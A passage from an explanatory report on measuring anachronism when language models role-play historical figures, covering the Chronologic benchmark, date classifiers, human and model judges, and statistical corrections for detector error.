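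Estimates for single passages are rough. The classifier in *Chronologic* has a typical error of about 17 years on a single answer, even on genuine texts. It is more informative to collect the estimates for many replies and compare their distribution with the one for authentic passages. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* expresses the difference between two distributions as one number. If *P*ᵢ is the share of authentic passages that the classifier places in decade *i*, *Q*ᵢ the share of the model's passages there, and *M*ᵢ the average of the two, then

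JSD = ½ Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ log₂(*Q*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ)

The divergence measures how much you learn, on average, from a passage's estimated date about whether the passage is authentic or from the model, if both are equally likely beforehand. It is 0 if the two distributions of dates are identical, since the date then gives no information about the source, and 1 if they do not overlap, since the date is then enough to identify the source.

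Suppose there are only two periods, before and after 1950, and the classifier puts 90 per cent of the authentic passages in the earlier one. The divergence is about 0.40 if it puts 20 per cent of the model's passages there, and about 0.014 if it puts 80 per cent there. The divergence is therefore not proportional to the difference in percentages, and a small value can still reflect a visible difference.

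Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens used this measure to test whether prompting alone can make a modern model write in the style of an earlier period. They trained a date classifier on American texts from 1810 to 2009. They gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style for at least 200 words. In one version they gave it a single example, and in another, twenty.

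The researchers gave the same paragraphs to GPT-1914, a small *period-only model*, meaning one trained only on texts written before a chosen date. They had trained it on books published between 1880 and 1914, excluding those in the test, at an estimated cost of 1,440 dollars. They also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a narrower set of material, in this case about 2,000 passages from other books of the same decade, each with its real continuation.

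| Source of the continuation | Divergence from real prose of 1905–1914 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

Underwood and colleagues do not say which logarithm base they used. Natural logarithms would lower the maximum from 1 to about 0.69 but would not change the ranking. The estimated dates for GPT-4o's prose peaked in the twenty-first century, and nineteen extra examples did not help.

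The sample passage is about the use of "cold light" in photography. In GPT-4o's continuation, cold light "has revolutionized the approach" to taking pictures, and the text moves on to wildlife and candid photography. GPT-1914's continuation begins with a reference to an explanation on page 4, then discusses paper coated with collodion. It sounds like a manual of the period, although there was no page 4 and the advice makes little sense.

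The fine-tuned model scores slightly better than GPT-1914, although only the fine-tuned model was trained on text written after 1914. This is a good reason to distrust the test. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the classifier, which had learned to estimate dates, relied on coarse features of style. A nurse who discussed Fleming's discovery in flawless 1925 prose might well pass. A low divergence shows that the style of the replies is about right on average, but it doesn't show whether their content fits the period.

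### What expert readers noticed

Underwood and colleagues therefore turned to human readers, and made the task harder for the models. They chose 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now see differently. An encyclopedia entry on Alsace treated it as part of Germany, which it was at the time. One on beriberi came from a time when writers often blamed the disease on a fungus rather than poor diet. A description of sunrise on the moon imagined rich colours, since its author had never seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere.

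For each passage, they wrote a short question to which the passage could be an answer, and put it to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They trained five versions of the fine-tuned model, each on about 200 questions and their passages, so that no version had to answer a question from its own training data.

Three experts then read 120 answers each and decided whether a writer of 1914 could plausibly have written them. They agreed 79.4 per cent of the time. That overstates how well they did, because they called about twice as many answers plausible as implausible, and two people who do this at random will often agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for such luck:

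κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.554, which implies that they would have agreed on about 54 per cent of the answers by chance alone.

The experts found the work difficult and often had to look things up. They also had to settle questions of degree, such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" They were not asked to judge the authentic passages in the same way, so it is unknown how many of those they would have rejected. They did not mark answers down for disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". These disclaimers appeared in as many as 20 per cent of one model's answers and would have counted as failures under the rules for Darwin.

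A second group of experts had a simpler task. They saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from the models and one from a real text, and had to pick out the real one.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible on its own | Chosen as the real text out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Text from 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

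Both methods rank the models in the same order, but the second is much easier to interpret, because an 80 per cent plausibility score means little unless we know what a real text would score. If readers could not tell the fine-tuned model's text from the real one, they would have chosen each about equally often. They chose the real text 83 times and the model's 45 times, so they could often see a difference that the date classifier barely detected.

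Side-by-side comparison probably works better because readers do not need a complete picture of 1914 in mind. They can compare the answer with the real text, and an answer that seemed acceptable alone may look wrong beside it. But readers can also recognise the real text for reasons unrelated to its date. Language models have habits of style that belong to no period, and a reader may identify the model's answer by those habits without noticing an anachronism. Asking readers to mark the words that decided their choice would help to show which of the two they had noticed.

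The method also needs a genuine answer from Darwin to every question, which limits what a tester can ask. A tester could have the model, as Darwin, write a letter to Syms Covington dated 18 May 1858 about the progress of his book, and show it to readers beside Darwin's own letter. The model or the readers may have memorised the real letter, though, so little-known letters are a better choice.

These experiments used models from 2024, and later models imitate the style of a given date far better. On *Chronologic*'s measure of how closely the estimated dates match those of genuine passages, where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 19.6 and GPT-6 Astra 99.3, with only a prompt. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require training on period prose from the start. Matching the apparent date of the style no longer requires such training. The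 best models now pass this test almost perfectly, so it cannot show which of them is better. Looking for individual anachronistic words and comparing texts side by side have therefore become more useful.

### Speech, spelling and overdone archaism

Most dated texts are books, but a persona is usually supposed to be talking. People say things they would not print, and new expressions are often spoken for years before they are published, so a comparison with books will flag some phrases that people of the period did say. Schmidt addressed this by comparing a modern script with scripts from the period. According to his article on the drama *Mad Men*, quoted by the blog Isegoria, the 1960s series *The Twilight Zone* never uses "feel good about" in more than 100 episodes. He also reports that films and television programmes of the 1960s used "I need to" at least ten times less often than modern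 scripts set in that decade, so genre alone does not explain why the phrase is rare in old books. No recordings exist from 1858, but letters and plays are closer to conversation than scientific treatises are.

Age and dialect matter too. Darwin learned to talk in the 1810s, so his English may have been a little older than that of the average book published in 1858. A classifier trained on American texts could easily misjudge a nurse from London. Social position can matter more than the date. In *Downton Abbey*, the kitchen maid Daisy uses "dogsbody", originally a naval term, to mean a menial worker two years before the OED's first record. Schmidt thinks somebody was probably saying it by then, but doubts that Daisy would have been among the first to use sailors' slang on land.

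Spelling can distort the estimated date in either direction. Darwin wrote "reflexion" in his letter of 1866, and a model could make otherwise modern prose appear older by scattering such spellings through it. Since the persona is speaking, it is reasonable to modernise the spelling of both the replies and the comparison texts before testing.

Errors in scanned books create false alarms. Printers in Jane Austen's time still used a long form of the letter *s*, which scanning software often reads as an *f*. "Someone" then becomes "fomeone", and the correct spelling looks much rarer in old books than it was. This affects a persona from 1800 more than one from 1858, by which time printers had given up the long *s*. Punctuation can also cause misses. Schmidt's program skipped phrases with apostrophes, so it overlooked "I'll be a monkey's uncle", which he agreed looked like an anachronism.

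Short replies contain too little text for any statistical test. If the visitor asks whether Captain FitzRoy is well and Darwin says "Very well, I believe", the reply would fit almost any date. *Chronologic* excludes answers shorter than a sentence from its date estimates. A tester could combine several short replies from the same conversation, as long as the sample excludes the visitor's words.

Finally, a model can make its prose too archaic. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-6's answers usually fall within four years of the requested date, but that strong models still exaggerate the differences between old prose and ours. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where real speakers would have said "you". A date classifier may miss this, because an expression that is too old and another that is too new can average out to the right year. For example, it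 might date a simulated Darwin to 1858 even if he said "I thank thee" and then mentioned the "primary driver" of variation. Counting phrases that had fallen out of use by the persona's date separately from phrases that had not yet come into use would catch both errors.

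## Testing institutions, attitudes and social setting

Suppose a model playing Darwin says, in flawless 1858 prose, that he has sent a note to *Nature* and will call at the natural history museum in South Kensington on his way home. Neither the journal nor the museum existed in 1858, but a word-frequency test would probably miss the mistake because "nature" and "museum" were ordinary words then. To catch it, a tester needs a list of institutions and the years in which each existed.

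### Offices, museums and money

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, used dates in this way to write questions about American presidents, such as whether a given president could have flown in an aeroplane while in office. The answer is yes if his term overlaps with the period in which aeroplanes were available. A persona who speaks on a single date *d* needs only a simpler test:

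start ≤ *d* ≤ end

Applied to Darwin on 1 June 1858, the test gives these results.

| Mentioned in a reply | Start | End | On 1 June 1858 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journal *Nature* | November 1869 | still published | Fails |
| The natural history museum in South Kensington | 1881 | still open | Fails |
| The South Kensington Museum | 1857 | renamed in 1899 | Passes |
| The East India Company's rule in India | before Darwin's birth | September 1858 | Passes |
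| The Secretary of State for India | September 1858 | 1947 | Fails |
| "Sir Richard Owen" | knighted in 1884 | died in 1892 | Fails |
| A price of "one pound fifty" | 1971 | still used | Fails |

The first entry is simple, because the publisher's post *Happy Birthday Nature!* (2019) dates the first issue to 4 November 1869. The museums need more care, because two different ones stood in South Kensington. According to Survey of London's *Natural History Museum* (1975), the natural history collections were still at the British Museum in Bloomsbury in 1858, and their new home in South Kensington was built between 1873 and 1881. The V&A, which collects art and design, was called the South Kensington Museum from 1857 to 1899, according to its website.

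A checker who failed every mention of a museum in South Kensington would therefore raise false alarms, and could reject a document that Darwin signed. In the Darwin Correspondence Project's *To the Chancellor of the Exchequer 18 November 1858*, he and eight other naturalists state that a "Museum of Economic Zoology" has been started there. The entry on the list has to name the specific museum.

Some institutions also begin in stages. According to UK Parliament's history of the East India Company, an act of 1858 moved the government of India from the company's directors to a Secretary of State. Archontology's *British India* records that the act received royal assent on 2 August, took effect on 1 September and was proclaimed in India on 1 November. All three dates are too late for Darwin on 1 June, but a clerk speaking in Calcutta that October might or might not have heard of the change. Wongchamcharoen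 and Glasserman handled such cases by defining a grey zone and dropping any president whose term fell within it. One such zone ran from the invention of the telephone to its first use in the White House.

Signed documents are a good source for people's titles. In the summer of 1858, Darwin and more than a hundred others signed the *Memorial of the promoters and cultivators of science*, which opposed moving the natural history collections out of the British Museum. Many signatories added their posts, including Thomas Bell as president of the Linnean Society, and Owen is listed without a "Sir". The document has at least one error, as the printer gave Joseph Dalton Hooker the wrong middle initial.

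Money and forms of address appear in private letters. On 8 June 1858 Darwin told Hooker that he had sent "1£" for the printing of a diploma. He began the letter "My dear Hooker" and ended it "Yours ever". A man of Darwin's class could have addressed a friend as "Dear Joseph", but it would have been unusual, so the tester can't judge the phrase by its date of first use. Similarly, the French had used kilograms since the 1790s, but an English gentleman would rarely have mentioned them. The tester has to count how often such usages appear, as with "I need to" in *Downton Abbey*.

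A language model can help write the list. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of pictures made by image generators, used one to suggest likely anachronisms for each picture and turn them into yes-or-no questions. For a person listening to music in the nineteenth century, the model suggested modern music devices, clothing and surroundings. This method works for headphones, but a model would be unlikely to suggest an office such as the Secretary of State for India. A safer method is to pick out every office, law, journal and society mentioned in the replies and look up each one.

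Relying on a model to work out the dates as well is riskier. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman found that GPT-4.1 was right more than 90 per cent of the time when it had only one start date to consider. Its mistakes were mostly close calls. It ruled out an in-office photograph of Zachary Taylor, president from 1849 to 1850, but accepted one of John Quincy Adams, who left office ten years before photography became practical. When asked whether several presidents had all been alive at once, in lists that mixed possible and impossible cases, it was right about 95 per cent of the time for pairs and 85 per cent for groups of four. Newer models probably do better, but giving the checker the dates removes the problem.

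Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman dropped questions about whether a president could have exchanged letters with another historical figure, because GPT-4.1 kept confusing what was possible with what was plausible. Rutherford Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower, for example, were both alive from 1890 to 1893, so their dates allow a correspondence, but Eisenhower was only two when Hayes died. Most questions about attitudes are also about plausibility.

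### Why attitudes are harder to test

Attitudes have no exact starting date, and people living at the same time disagree. The benchmark *Chronologic* includes a question about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922, answered that Indians had taken the lead themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. A colonial government commission had written in 1882 that Macaulay's support for English decided the matter. Both answers come from historical sources, but a model playing Basu would be wrong to give the commission's answer.

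Even a signed document can be poor evidence of the signer's attitudes. The memorial that Darwin signed in the summer of 1858 says that the chief aim of natural history is to show the harmony of nature and "the unity of the Creative Cause". At the time, he was writing a book that explained species without separate acts of creation. Survey of London suggests that the wording is probably Owen's. In November Darwin signed the second petition, which accepted that the collections would move, although the Darwin Correspondence Project notes that he thought it inconsistent to sign both. A tester who took the first memorial as a statement of Darwin's beliefs would penalize a model for portraying him more accurately.

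Readers also bring expectations about the past. Yakura and colleagues describe an "illusion of moral decline", the tendency to think that people used to be more moral than they are now. In an experiment with 240 people, talking to a model trained only on text from before 1930 reduced this illusion, compared with talking to a modern model. A reader with this illusion may prefer a high-minded portrayal of Darwin to an accurate one.

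This can tempt judges to reward caricature. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of simulated people, defines a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates its subject's distinctive traits, making the subject easy to identify. By this definition, a simulated Darwin is a caricature if every answer mentions Providence, the Empire and the proper place of women, but not if he just holds some opinions typical of 1858, since real people held them too. A judge who only checks whether a reply sounds Victorian will give the caricature the top score.

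*TimeCapsule* argues that models also commonly make the opposite error, readily copying nineteenth-century diction but keeping modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions. A test of attitudes therefore has to penalise both replies that are too modern and replies that are too Victorian. The most direct way to do this is to specify whose view the model should give, then compare its reply with what such people wrote.

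### The questions in Chronologic

Underwood and colleagues built *Chronologic*, published in September 2026, on such comparisons. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and novels. They drew books at random from a large collection of scanned volumes and left out famous authors. They then added missing perspectives: books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books in English published in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. Published writing still over-represents educated people, and about two-thirds of the questions come from the last fifty years of the period.

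The model speaks as a type of writer rather than a famous individual. Each question has a *context frame*, a short description of the source the answer should resemble. For factual questions, the frame may give only a country and a date, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". For questions on which opinions differ, the frame also describes the author and the kind of book. Basu's frame describes him as a physician, nationalist and historian.

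There are three groups of questions:

- In 359 *cloze* questions, the model fills in a missing phrase, clause or sentence.
- In 273 *generation* questions, it writes a short passage to fit a context, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel.
- The other 234 test knowledge and reasoning. One, from an engineering textbook of 1895, asks for the force needed to move part of a lathe that weighs five hundredweight.

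The last group includes 62 questions that the model should decline. One is framed by a description of a radio hobbyist's textbook of 1924 and is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. Ferrite rod antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information". The wrong options include compact size and high sensitivity, which are real advantages of the antenna. But the prompt includes an instruction to reply "insufficient information" when a question could not have been answered at the time, so these questions are easier than the ones a visitor might ask a model playing Darwin without warning.

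Every question has one or more genuine answers from texts of the period, along with wrong answers called *distractors*. Some distractors come from other texts of the period written from a different point of view, some from later books, and others from language models. One question asks what can be said about the soul after death, in the manner of a New York theosophical magazine of 1903. A distractor written by a model states theosophical doctrine correctly but begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a theosophist writing for other theosophists would have had no reason to say.

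A model that had memorised the books could do well on the benchmark without understanding the period. To test for this, Underwood and colleagues took passages from 16 of the books, removed names that nobody could guess from the context, and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts. When given a choice of names instead, models that guessed better on a book did no better on the benchmark questions about it (correlation −0.014). This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain those four models' scores, but the newest was GPT-5.4, and later models may have memorised more.

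### Scoring an answer step by step

Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades answers to 520 of the simpler questions as pass or fail. It sees the model's answer and the genuine one without labels, and decides which is more accurate and relevant or calls a tie. The model passes if its answer wins or ties. The researchers tested the judge on pairs where they knew the right verdict. It accepted a wrong answer 2.7 per cent of the time, and they estimate that it rejects a good one 4.2 per cent of the time.

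The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, involve too many matters of degree for a simple pass or fail. For these, Underwood and colleagues use a *Bradley–Terry model*, which works much like the ratings of chess players. It gives each answer a strength θ, chosen so that the differences in strength best explain which answers beat which:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

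If two answers are equally strong, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95 per cent.

One question is based on an 1861 work about coastal guns by J. G. Barnard, an American army engineer. Rifled guns, whose grooved barrels made them more accurate, had recently appeared. The question is whether they would replace all smooth-bore guns, and what use the new 15-inch smooth-bores would be. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared every pair of reference answers twice, once in each order, and chose the one that better fitted the context. It had a human-written list of reasons for rejecting answers to this question. The comparisons gave these strengths.

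| Reference answer | Strength θ |
|---|---|
| Barnard, first passage | +4.33 |
| Barnard, second passage | +1.40 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | +1.34 |
| Written by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| British text of 1873 | −2.33 |
| Text of 1864 about a siege | −3.12 |

Gemini's passage shows too much hindsight, because it confidently predicts that rifled guns will win in the end. The two lowest-ranked answers are genuine texts of the period that do not fit the context. The 1873 text uses British terms and treats heavy rifled guns as established, though they were still unproven in 1861, and the 1864 text is about attacking earthworks rather than stopping ships.

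The judge could hardly separate Claude's passage from Barnard's second one. The formula gives the real passage only a 51 or 52 per cent chance of winning. It also gives Barnard's first passage a 95 per cent chance of beating his second, so a passage's strength measures more than its authenticity.

To score a new answer, the judge compares it with every reference answer, again in both orders. GPT-4o wrote that the two kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This wording probably counted against the answer, because it assumes an outcome Barnard could not have known. The answer beat the two misplaced texts but lost to both of the other models' passages, and scored −1.65.

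The last step turns the strength into a score. If Δ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the genuine answers, then

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(2.2 + *b*Δ))

where *b* is a slope estimated from genuine answers and distractors that the researchers held back and scored as if a model had written them. An answer exactly as strong as the average genuine one has a Δ of 0 and scores 90. GPT-4o was about 4.5 below the average and scored 15.9.

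Underwood and colleagues chose the figure of 90 to make these scores comparable with the pass-or-fail ones. Without it, an average genuine answer would have scored between 33 and 65. A generation score of 70 therefore does not mean that 70 per cent of the answers could pass for real ones.

Style has a separate score, *date fidelity*, which uses the date classifier described earlier. The classifier makes errors on genuine texts too, so the researchers rank its error on each answer among its errors on genuine passages of similar date and length. If the model's style were indistinguishable from the real thing, these ranks would spread evenly between 0 and 1. *W* is the average distance between the actual ranks and an even spread. It reaches 0.5 if every answer seems more modern than all the genuine passages. *W*₀ is the value that samples of genuine passages produce by chance. Then

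date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, *W* − *W*₀) / (0.5 − *W*₀))

If *W* is 0.14 and *W*₀ is 0.05, the excess is 0.09 out of a possible 0.45, so the score is 80. A model whose *W* is no greater than *W*₀ scores 100.

To check the judge, Underwood and colleagues showed six people 90 pairs of answers by different models, with two people judging each pair. The two agreed 66.7 per cent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry ranking agreed with a person 68.9 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, which lowers both figures. The automated ranking is therefore about as good as another human reader, though human readers are not very consistent at this task. The published results leave out Anthropic's models because Claude models act as judges, so Anthropic's models would need a different judge.

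### What the models scored

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
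| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores near the maximum for date fidelity, but its generation score of 71.4 is well below the 90 of an average genuine answer. It can write in the style of 1884 and still say things that the writer described in the frame would not have said. Underwood and colleagues treat generation gaps of at least 11 points as statistically significant, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 are effectively tied. They also estimate that each 10-point gap between two models makes a reader 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. By that estimate, a reader would choose GPT-6 Astra's answer over GPT-4o's about 73 per cent of the time.

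For the row marked "wrong contexts", the researchers shuffled the frames, so GPT-5.4 might have to answer Basu's question as a different writer. Its generation score fell by almost 14 points and its other two scores by 6 or 7, which shows that the model was using the frames. But even with the wrong frames it did better than GPT-4.1 with the right ones, which suggests that much of the score depends on general skill or on clues in the question.

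After fine-tuning on 340 questions and answers from other books of the period, GPT-4.1 rose from 65.8 to 98.9 on date fidelity and gained about 10 points on generation, but it lost 27 points on cloze questions. It also scored 88.4 on a measure of how much the answers read like a human's writing rather than a model's, compared with 23.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Underwood and colleagues advise giving this measure little weight because fine-tuning raises the score so easily.

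Talkie-1930, a model trained only on text from before 1930, did much better on a different test. When a model's internals are public, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the genuine answer and the distractors, without having it write anything. Before instruction tuning, Talkie-1930 ranked the genuine answer first in 39.5 per cent of cloze questions and 24.9 per cent of generation questions, compared with 10.8 and 8.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on this test because they assign higher probabilities to answers in modern prose than to the genuine ones.

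However, Talkie-1930 struggles to follow the instructions when it has to write. Its generation score of 32.9 is above GPT-4o's but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Its prose also sounds about 13 years too modern on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the end of the period. It may be more useful to a researcher who wants to know how likely a statement was in 1910 than to a pupil who wants to talk to a character from that year.

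### Too much period manner

The strongest models tend to exaggerate the period, and their misplaced "thee" and "thou" are one example. Critics call such dialogue "Wardour Street" English, after a London street once known for imitation antiques. Underwood and colleagues also found that women in the models' fiction can become exaggeratedly pious. Asking for a "Victorian" view makes the problem worse by prompting stiff remarks about propriety, which is one reason the frames describe a particular writer instead.

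A judge who expected Darwin to sound like a solemn Victorian sage might well mark down his letter to Hooker of 8 June 1858 as too casual. Darwin wrote it in pencil while lying on a sofa with a boil. He had been convinced that Hooker would call his manuscript "all bosh", and he says that a gentleman who did him an unrequested service and then demanded payment would be "a shabby dog".

Pastiche can also be too vague. In one informal trial, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked which two came from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s. One of the two decoys, written by a language model, described a sleeve that widened toward the elbow and gave "a light and graceful effect". Claude pointed out that it named no fabric or style of sleeve, though a fashion writer's readers needed to know what to ask for. A genuine sentence listed blue pique, white nainsook and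 Valenciennes lace without further comment. Claude also identified the other decoy as British and about forty years too old.

Underwood and colleagues took model answers that had scored below 50, paired each with the genuine answer, and asked the model that had written it to choose the better one. The reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They may partly have been noticing traits of machine-written text rather than a mismatch with the period. Even so, the result shows that a multiple-choice test would overestimate how well a model can write as someone from the period, since choosing a real answer is easier than writing a convincing one.

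Counting can also measure exaggeration of this kind. If 2% of Darwin's letters to friends mentioned Providence and 30% of simulated ones did, the model would be mentioning it fifteen times too often. The count should also cover what a caricature leaves out, such as jokes, complaints about health and the names of particular plants.

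## Measuring the errors of the detector

Suppose a detector (a dictionary check, a date classifier or a language model acting as judge) flags 54 of 400 replies by a simulated Darwin. If it flags the same share of real letters from 1858, the 54 flags are no evidence of anachronism. If it flags none of the letters, most of the 54 are probably real anachronisms.

### Genuine texts through the same detector

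An *authentic baseline* is a set of genuine texts from the period that the tester runs through the same detector to measure how often it raises false alarms. The texts need to match the model's replies in date, genre and length.

Date matters because software tends to handle older language less well. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports an experiment in which an emotion classifier became steadily less accurate as its texts became more archaic. Letters from 1890 could therefore understate the false-alarm rate for a persona from 1858. Genre matters because a detector built on books may flag ordinary talk. Length matters because a longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound sentences, it will flag about 10 per cent of sound ten-sentence replies.

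Underwood and colleagues point out that an estimate of 1907 for a text supposedly from 1880 means little until we know what the classifier estimates for real texts from 1880. *Chronologic* therefore compares each answer with genuine passages from within ten years of its target date.

Little-known letters are best here too, because a language model that recognises a famous letter may approve it for that reason, which would make the model's false-alarm rate look too low. A judge may also flag replies because they sound machine-written, and testing the judge on Victorian letters would not reveal this. The baseline should therefore include some model replies that expert readers have checked and found free of anachronisms.

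### From flags to a rate

Suppose 10 per cent of replies are anachronistic, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound replies. In 1,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 anachronistic ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronistic replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound replies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All replies | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

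The detector flags 13.5 per cent of the replies, and a third of its flags are wrong. As the role-playing model improves and produces fewer anachronisms, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. If only 1 per cent of the replies were anachronistic, the detector would flag about 59 in 1,000, and about 50 of those flags would be wrong.

A tester who knows the detector's two error rates can work back to the true rate:

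true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10 per cent. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models and show that the uncorrected rate can be wrong in either direction. With the error rates above, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than a third of replies are anachronistic and too low when more than a third are. If the detector flags a smaller share of replies than its false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which a tester should report as zero.

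The correction is unreliable when the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If the difference is only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can move the result by about nine points.

The difference can also vary with the model whose replies the detector is checking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for both models can produce a ranking that looks certain but is wrong.

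A detector's error rates could easily differ between models. Suppose two models both make mistakes in 20 per cent of their replies. One uses modern words, and the detector catches 90 per cent of its mistakes. The other writes good period prose, which makes its hindsight harder to spot, and the detector catches only half. If the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of each model's error-free replies, it flags 22 per cent of the first model's replies and 14 per cent of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 20 and about 11 per cent, so the second model appears to make mistakes just over half as often as the first. The tester therefore has to measure the detector's errors separately for each model.

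### How many replies to check

Even a perfect detector leaves some uncertainty, because the tester sees only a sample of replies. If 40 of 400 independent replies are anachronistic, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is roughly

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400)

or 7 to 13 per cent. With an imperfect detector, the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

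variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁] / (*d* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* replies, θ is the corrected rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate measured on *m*₀ sound texts, and *d* is the detection rate measured on *m*₁ anachronistic ones. If the tester has 400 replies and measured the detector on 200 sound texts and 100 anachronistic ones, the interval around 10 per cent widens to about 5 to 15 per cent. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate contributes about twenty times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the detection rate, because most replies are sound. Extra effort should therefore go into collecting more sound texts.

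When there are no failures, the simple formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, so a different calculation is needed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for small samples in general. If experts find no anachronisms in 100 replies, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, is 5 per cent. This bound is about 3 per cent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of replies. If the experts notice only 90 per cent of anachronisms, it rises to about 3.3 per cent.

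All these figures assume that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation are not. The model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so if Darwin mentions the success of the *Origin* in his second reply, he may keep referring to it. Ten flags can then come from one mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard formula for how much such grouping inflates the variance:

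design effect = 1 + ρ(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of replies per conversation, and ρ measures how alike replies in the same conversation are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all pass or fail together. If 400 replies come from 40 conversations of ten and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 400 replies then give about as much precision as 108 independent ones, and the interval for a 10 per cent rate becomes 4 to 16 per cent.

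Asking one question many times causes the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. A sample with that much error is only as informative as an independent sample less than a ninth of its size. The simplest remedy is to use many different questions and start a new conversation for each. For longer conversations, a tester can calculate one failure rate per conversation and treat each rate as a single observation. About 50 conversations is a sensible minimum, since *GYROval* notes that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are fewer groups.

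### Models as detectors

Language models are obvious candidates for checking thousands of replies, and they do very well on simple cases. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a task with sentences like one where Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman gave GPT-4.1 harder material in November 2025. They used lists of statements about American presidents in which all the statements were possible, all were impossible, or half were each. There were 100 lists of each kind, so both error rates can be calculated.

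GPT-4.1 caught 99.5 per cent of the impossible statements and wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent of the possible ones when each statement involved one president and one invention and the statements came in lists of six. It did worse when asked whether several presidents had all been alive at once.

| Presidents in each group | Impossible groups caught | Possible groups rejected, in all-possible lists | Possible groups rejected, in mixed lists |
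|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.4% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 20.3% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |

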